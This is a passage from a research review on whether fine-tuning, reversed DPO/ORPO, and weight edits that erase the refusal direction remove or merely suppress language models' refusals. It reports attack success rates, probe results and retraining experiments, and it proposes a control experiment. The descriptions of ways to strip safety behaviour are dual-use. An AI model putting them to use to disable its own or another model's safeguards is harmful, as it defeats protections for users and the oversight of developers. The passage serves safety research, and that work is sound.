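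Even a probe that detects harm can't show whether the model uses that information. In the original models, for example, the length probe could tell long requests from short ones just before the answer with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, but this isn't evidence that the models use length to decide what to refuse. Zhao and colleagues showed that changing the harmfulness direction changes what chat models do, so those models do use it. Cao and colleagues did not run such interventions and make no causal claim about their fine-tuned models.

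Strengthening the harmfulness signal inside a fine-tuned model would test whether the signal still affects the model's answers. If refusals returned, the steps from recognition to refusal would still work at least in part. Adding the refusal direction would test only the last step, which produces the words of refusal. Retraining the model to refuse is a less direct test because the training could rebuild a missing step.

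### Does harmful fine-tuning damage the refusal structure?

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) appears to contradict the idea that fine-tuning leaves recognition in place. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples and concluded that training displaces and destabilises the internal structures behind refusal. They describe these structures as a cone, which consists of several refusal directions and all their mixtures with non-negative weights. If the columns of $B_0$ are the original directions, the part of an internal state $h$ that lies along them is $B_0B_0^{\top}h$. Alignment is the cosine similarity between $h$ and this part, and projected magnitude is the length of this part.

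To see whether the directions themselves had moved, Asif and Amiri estimated them again during training. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ are the angles between the $k$-dimensional spaces that the old and new directions span, the drift is

$$\text{drift} = 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\theta_i$$

| Measure | Before training | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Projected magnitude | 1.00 | 0.68 |
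| Drift | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% |

A drift of 0.31 means an average cosine of 0.69, or about 46 degrees if all the angles are equal. These figures come from a training method that edits the model's internal states and leaves its weights frozen, but Asif and Amiri report the same trends for LoRA.

The two teams mostly measured different things. Asif and Amiri measured structures tied to refusal, and Cao and colleagues also found that the refusal direction lost much of its separation when refusal weakened. The harmfulness signal at the end of the request stayed intact in Cao and colleagues' models, but Asif and Amiri did not measure that signal separately.

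One of Asif and Amiri's other results even fits the idea that recognition survives. After LoRA training on the ten examples, attack success on AdvBench was 70.5%, but the answers still scored 0.89 out of 1 for awareness that the request was harmful. Many answers must therefore have shown some awareness of the harm while still complying.

The measurements don't establish how much of the damage is specific to refusal. They include no equivalent of the length probe, so some of the drift may be a general effect of fine-tuning. They also track only harmful requests. If harmless requests shift in the same way, alignment can fall while the distance between the two groups stays the same.

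The two papers report different results on behaviour. After LoRA training on harmless school mathematics problems, Asif and Amiri's Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 34 to 39%, depending on the test. Cao and colleagues trained the same model with LoRA on problems from the same dataset, and it complied with 0.3% of harmful requests in all three runs. Both evaluations include AdvBench requests, so different test requests can't fully explain the gap. The judges and training settings may also differ in ways that affect the results.

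RefusalGuard, a training method that penalises changes along the original refusal directions, provides some evidence that changes to the refusal structure weaken refusals. A moderate penalty lowered the attack success rate at the end of training from 41% to 12%, while a general ability score fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. However, the penalty also restricts training in general. An equally strong penalty on randomly chosen directions would show how much of the benefit comes from protecting the refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) instead trains models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely.

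### From harmless examples to preference pairs

Cao and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on harmless data. They did not train any models on preference pairs, so applying their result to reversed DPO or ORPO is an inference.

Evidence from training on harmful data is similar. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal harmfulness signal hardly changed. According to their project page, the refusal signal also hardly changed, which would not match the large changes that Cao and colleagues and Asif and Amiri found. Cao and colleagues also cite *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), which trained on a few harmful examples and then applied a frozen probe just before the answer. The probe still ranked most requests correctly, but its original threshold no longer worked.

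The closest evidence on DPO itself concerns toxic language. Cao and colleagues report that *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO taught a model to bypass its internal directions for toxicity without removing them. If reversed DPO works similarly, it would leave the model's recognition of harm in place and bypass the refusal.

Reversed pairs could still have a stronger effect than the training in Cao and colleagues' experiment, because they explicitly penalise refusals and contain only harmful requests. The loss neither rewards nor penalises a model for forgetting that a request is harmful. The outcome could also depend on the run. A probe might show that the harmfulness signal is intact in Baichuan 2 7B, which still worked after reversed DPO, but badly damaged in Llama 2 13B, which could barely answer.

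Separate signals for harm and refusal may also help explain why training on a few kinds of harmful request changes how a model responds to many others. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly acts on the shared refusal signal, so weakening it for fraud, for example, could also weaken it for malware. They left testing this to future work.

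### Base models already refuse some requests

Whether training has removed a refusal also depends on how the model behaved before safety training. The natural comparison is the base model, which may also refuse some requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. These rates are approximate because they come from phrase matching.

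Some of the refusals may come from text by chat assistants in the pretraining data. Two of the three models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, were released after ChatGPT, and their developers have not fully described the data. In both, erasing the chat version's refusal direction from the base model greatly reduced refusals, so safety training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release. It also refused about half of the requests, but erasing the direction had little effect.

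One of the researchers later tested Pythia 12B, a model trained on an older public text collection. It refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With a system instruction describing a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, often replying that it did not understand or could not help. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and some of its refusals have little to do with harm. This may be why Hossain and colleagues found no refusals among the ten responses they read from a small Llama 3 base model.

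Some base models refuse harmful requests even without safety training, so exactly reversing that training would not always bring the refusal rate to zero. If a fine-tuned model refuses 5% of harmful requests and its base model refused more, the fine-tuning has also weakened refusals that came from pretraining.

A probe at the end of the request could also succeed on a model that had lost everything safety training added. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that harmfulness is already decodable in base models.

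## Whether refusals return with further training

Retraining uses behaviour to test whether a model could still refuse, which a probe can't show. If the model's refusals are only suppressed, a little further training may bring them back, whereas a model that has lost them must learn them again. The two cases are hard to tell apart because safety data can teach any model to refuse, even one that has never refused.

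### Refusals that return around an edit

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) stopped five chat models from refusing by editing their weights to erase the refusal direction $\hat r$, as in abliteration. The edited layers could no longer write along $\hat r$ at all in the three Llama models, and wrote along it less in the other two. They then fine-tuned the edited models in two ways, neither aimed at restoring refusals. They used SFT on about 262,000 general instructions and answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. The table shows refusal rates on 100 harmful requests.

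| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

SFT reversed 69% of the edit's effect on average, and reinforcement learning reversed 2%. To see whether SFT had undone the edit itself, Glass and colleagues measured how much of the lost writing along $\hat r$ had come back:

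$$\rho=\frac{\lVert\hat r^{\top}W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert\hat r^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert\hat r^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\rVert-\lVert\hat r^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

$W$ stands for the edited weight matrices, and a value of 1 would mean full restoration. After SFT, the average was 0.01 and the highest value was 0.019, so the edit stayed almost intact even though the refusals had returned.

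As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a model refuses when two internal signals add up to more than 3. For a harmful request, the signal along $\hat r$ is 4 and another signal is 1. The edit removes the first, the total drops to 1, and the model complies. If fine-tuning then raises the second signal to 3.5, the model refuses again, although the first is still zero. The model needs to tell which requests should trigger the second signal, and the frozen probe results suggest that such information often survives fine-tuning.

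Glass and colleagues did not trace the new mechanism behind the recovered refusals, and it may still partly involve the direction $\hat r$. Fine-tuning changed the weights along $\hat r$ more than along random directions, but the new pattern of weights had little in common with the old one (a cosine similarity of 0.07 in the fully edited models). The layers may therefore have begun to write along $\hat r$ in response to different inputs. Applying the edit again after fine-tuning would show whether the recovered refusals depend on $\hat r$.

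The models may also have relearned some of their refusals from the SFT data. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the SFT answers were refusals, or roughly 260 examples. As a control, they ran the same SFT on the unedited models, whose average refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%. But most of these models already refused nearly everything, so their rates could not rise much. SOLAR started lower, and its rate rose from 60% to 79%, which suggests that models can learn refusals from this data.

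The failure of reinforcement learning to restore refusals doesn't mean that they were harder to recover with that method. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model itself produces, and a model that rarely refuses produces few refusals to reward. The reinforcement learning runs also used different data and fewer, smaller training steps, and Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods.

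### Recovery from a handful of examples

The less data a model needs to start refusing again, the less likely it is that the data taught it to refuse from scratch. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, weakened the safety behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by supervised fine-tuning on harmless instructions. After training on 100 of these, attack success rose from 6% to 75% for the standard Llama model, and from 0% to 86% for a version with extra safety training. Ten safety examples then brought the rate down to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless instructions, 50 safety examples were enough. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that a single safety example fully restored safety in five models, regardless of how many harmful examples had weakened them.

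A rate of 0% could also mean that the examples taught a model to decline almost everything. Multiple-choice tests of ability might not reveal this, so a recovery experiment should include harmless requests.

Guo and colleagues also restored refusals without any training by starting each answer with a fixed apology. This cut attack success from 86% to 35% in the version mentioned above, and from 60% to 2% in one with much more safety training. Adding an apology doesn't change the model's weights, so they conclude that fine-tuning had left its knowledge of safety in place and broken the link to refusal. But any model trained on text with many apologies may continue one with a refusal. Testing the same apology on a model without safety training, and before answers to harmless requests, would show how much of the effect depends on recognising harm.

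They also copied internal states from the safe model into the weakened one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 97% of the original preference for refusal tokens over compliant ones. That state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it amounts to copying the start of the answer, and the result is weak evidence about where the fault is.

### Retraining models weakened with pairs

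These experiments did not use preference pairs to weaken refusals, but Zhang and colleagues did, using DPO and ORPO, two of the six fine-tuning methods they compared. They then tried to make the weakened models safe again by applying each of the six methods to every weakened version of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which gave 36 combinations per model. The main retraining data were 950 pairs from SafeRLHF, a public collection in which the preferred response is the safer one.

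The table shows attack success for the two paired methods. The rates after retraining are calculated from the changes Zhang and colleagues report, so they may be off by about one percentage point.

| First weakened with | Llama 3.1, weakened | Llama 3.1, after DPO | Llama 3.1, after ORPO | Gemma 2, weakened | Gemma 2, after DPO | Gemma 2, after ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74% | 74% | 42% | 9% | 6% | 42% |
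| QLoRA | 68% | 70% | 40% | 11% | 8% | 43% |
| AdaLoRA | 76% | 0% | 41% | 2% | 0% | 41% |
| IA3 | 52% | 0% | 37% | 2% | 0% | 42% |
| DPO | 41% | 4% | 39% | 23% | 26% | 42% |
| ORPO | 76% | 0% | 38% | 80% | 41% | 44% |

Two weakened versions of Llama 3.1 were about equally harmful before DPO. DPO lowered attack success by 76 points in the version weakened with ORPO and by 0 points in the one weakened with LoRA. It also reduced Llama 3.1's average ability score by 4 to 12 points. The loss was largest in the LoRA version, so DPO had changed that model without making it safer.

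When Zhang and colleagues retrained the LoRA version with ORPO instead, attack success fell from 74% to 42%, not far above the original model's 35%. The earlier failure to restore refusals was therefore specific to one combination of methods. It doesn't show that LoRA had removed the model's ability to refuse while ORPO had only suppressed it.

The successful DPO runs also did more than restore Llama 3.1's original behaviour. They lowered its rate to about 0%, far below the rate before the model was weakened, so DPO must have added caution or otherwise changed the answers. Some of those answers may be bland or incoherent.

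With a second set of 500 pairs, DPO again had little effect on a model weakened with LoRA, lowering attack success by 5 points. On a model weakened with ORPO, DPO lowered it by 11 points, compared with 76 for the first set, while SFT with LoRA lowered it by 27. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the retraining data, although Zhang and colleagues report only one figure per combination.

The ORPO results show the influence of the data most clearly. Retraining with ORPO on the SafeRLHF pairs brought all twelve models to attack success rates between 37% and 44%, whether they had started at 2% or 80%. It raised attack success in five of the six Gemma 2 versions. The version that was meant to be weakened with IA3 had kept its refusals, and safety training raised its attack success rate from 2% to 42%.

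A likely reason is that ORPO's loss includes a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response, which only has to be safer than the rejected one and may not be a refusal. A model that refuses firmly can become less safe by imitating such responses. The rates did not converge the same way on the second dataset, but ORPO raised attack success there in ten of the twelve models. A drop in attack success after such training is therefore poor evidence that old refusals have returned.

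Zhang and colleagues draw a different conclusion about Gemma 2 from the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate states into the tokens they favour. For one harmful request, the later layers of the LoRA version still favoured words of apology, while those of the ORPO version favoured harmful words. They conclude that ORPO had rewritten the model's processing and not merely suppressed the refusal. But ORPO was also the only method that made Gemma 2 comply with most requests, so its last layers should favour compliant words whether or not it could still refuse. Retraining the ORPO version with DPO cut attack success from 80% to 41%, but a model without any refusals might have improved as much, so this doesn't settle whether ORPO removed the refusals or only suppressed them.

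### Retraining with safe answers or old internal states

Gong and colleagues used no preference pairs, but the data influenced their results in the same way. They retrained weakened models by SFT on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, also from a SafeRLHF collection. Six versions of Llama 2-Chat 7B started with attack success rates between 10% and 90%, and all ended between 61% and 67%. Two of them had been fine-tuned only on harmless mathematics problems, and the safety training raised their rates from 10% to over 60%. By contrast, Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples, so the content of the responses evidently matters more than the number of examples.

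Gong and colleagues' own method worked better on this model. It trains the weakened model to match the original model's internal representations of 50 harmful requests, without using written responses. Of the four versions weakened with harmful data, three returned to rates of 6% or less, and the fourth fell from 86% to 26%. The method also brought three other models to within 3 points of their original rates.

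These models must still have been able to write refusals, because the training gave them none to imitate. However, the training used the original model's internal states as its target, so it can either supply a missing distinction between harmful and harmless requests or reconnect a surviving one to refusal.

Mistral 7B did not recover. Its attack success rate was 64% originally and stayed between 81% and 85% after this retraining. Gong and colleagues attribute this to its limited safety training, which would fit the idea that retraining can only restore safety behaviour the model already had. But Mistral may also have failed to recover because the weakly trained original provided weak targets for retraining, or because they retrained it with smaller steps than the other models.

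### Repeated rounds

Zhang and colleagues used ORPO to weaken and then retrain Llama 3.1's refusals over five rounds. The effects changed gradually from round to round, which would not happen if fine-tuning only switched refusals off and on. With the SafeRLHF pairs, each weakening tended to raise attack success less than the one before, and each retraining left attack success higher than the previous retraining had. General ability also declined modestly. With the second dataset, retraining lowered attack success from 74% to 63% in the first round, but after that the rate settled at about 77% and barely changed with either kind of training.

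They also retrained the model on the same pairs that had weakened it, with the labels swapped back. These pairs were the most effective retraining data, but the model still did not return to its earlier state, and the rates after weakening and after retraining moved closer together. ORPO was unlikely to reverse the weakening exactly, because swapping the labels gives its imitation term a new target instead of undoing the earlier updates.

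Gong and colleagues ran three rounds of SFT on harmful data, each followed by their own retraining method. The harmful SFT became less effective at weakening the models' safety behaviours over successive rounds, while the retraining continued to restore those behaviours in Llama 2 and Beaver.

### The control that the test needs

Recovery speed means little without knowing how fast a model learns to refuse for the first time. Let $T_w$ be the number of refusal examples that a weakened model needs to reach a chosen refusal rate, and $T_n$ the number needed by a comparable model that never learned to refuse. The saving is

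$$S = 1-\frac{T_w}{T_n}$$

If the weakened model needs 20 examples and the other model needs 400, the weakened model needs 95% fewer, and something useful has probably survived. If the other model needs only 25, the weakened model needs just 20% fewer, and most of the apparent recovery is ordinary learning.

Refusals are easy to learn. Lu and colleagues taught them with 1,000 examples but did not look for the smallest number that would work. Guo and colleagues used ten, but their result can't establish that ten are too few for a model to learn refusal from nothing, because that would require giving the same ten examples to a model that never refused.

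An untouched base model would be a poor control because it may already refuse some requests. A better experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same ordinary instructions, adding refusals for only one copy. Both copies would then be trained on the same reversed pairs, and afterwards on the same refusals. The only planned difference would be whether the model had earlier been trained to refuse. Researchers would measure refusals of unseen harmful requests, over-refusal and general ability throughout the retraining, and repeat the experiment with several seeds.

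Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues ran this control, and no study found so far has run it on models weakened with preference pairs. Researchers do use it in work on machine unlearning, where they try to make a model forget part of its training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use that term, argues that the right reference is a model that never trained on that data.

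Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran such a comparison on facts. Kaleem taught two small language models, with 124 million and 596 million parameters, the birth cities of invented people, then used several methods to make the models forget 48 of these facts. One method, negative preference optimisation, resembles the part of DPO that lowers the probability of the rejected response. Kaleem also trained models that never saw the 48 facts, and others in which the facts were suppressed by design, by freezing the lower layers and training the upper layers not to give the answers.

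To measure relearning, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. The models with suppressed facts improved more than the never-taught model, with AUROC values of 0.65 to 0.80, where 0.5 means no difference. After negative preference optimisation, probes found no more trace of the facts than in the never-taught model, but relearning was somewhat faster, with AUROC values of 0.58 to 0.69. The lower of these values are weak evidence, because Kaleem measured relearning in only one never-taught model and could not tell how much such models differ by chance.

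The design is harder to apply to refusals. A model can't work out one invented person's birth city from another's, so if retraining on half the facts improves its answers about the other half, that suggests it still remembered them. But a model that learns to refuse help with fraud also learns to refuse help with malware, even if it never refused before. Testing on unseen kinds of harm therefore can't replace a comparison with a model that was never taught to refuse.

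### Reading fast and slow recovery

Even a large saving would not prove that the old refusals were intact. Fine-tuning might have destroyed the link from recognising harm to refusing but left weights from which the model can quickly rebuild it. Kaleem suggests a similar explanation for the fast relearning of facts that probes no longer detect. It would help to compare how the model gets from recognising harm to refusing before weakening and after recovery. This comparison is needed because refusals can return without the original edit being undone, as Glass and colleagues' results show.

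Recognition of harm comes partly from pretraining. If both copies in the proposed experiment recovered within ten examples, they might be using that recognition, and we could not tell from the test whether anything from the safety training had survived. Fast recovery is therefore a sign of suppression only to the extent that it is faster than learning to refuse for the first time.

Slow recovery does not prove removal either, because a model trained on reversed pairs may start retraining with refusals far less probable than in a model that never learned them. Kaleem found this effect with facts. Every model trained to forget gave the correct city a much lower probability than the never-taught model did, typically by a factor of more than 2,000.

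In an invented example, a model refuses once its log-odds of refusing reach 2. The model that was never taught to refuse starts at −2 and gains 1 with each pass over the data, so it starts refusing after four passes. The weakened model starts at −12 and gains 2 with each pass, so it takes seven. It learns twice as fast, probably because some of its earlier refusal training has survived, but it takes longer because it starts further away. Researchers should therefore record the starting point and the rate of change as well as the time to recovery.

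Experiments on image models also show that slow relearning can have other causes. In *UNO* (2025), generators made to forget a class of handwritten digits relearned it more slowly than a model trained without it, while those made to forget an attribute of faces relearned it faster. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning a training goal, so a model could relearn slowly because its developers made learning harder.

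General damage to a model could have the same effect. Llama 2 13B could barely answer after reversed DPO, and a model in that state might have to relearn how to write before it could refuse again.
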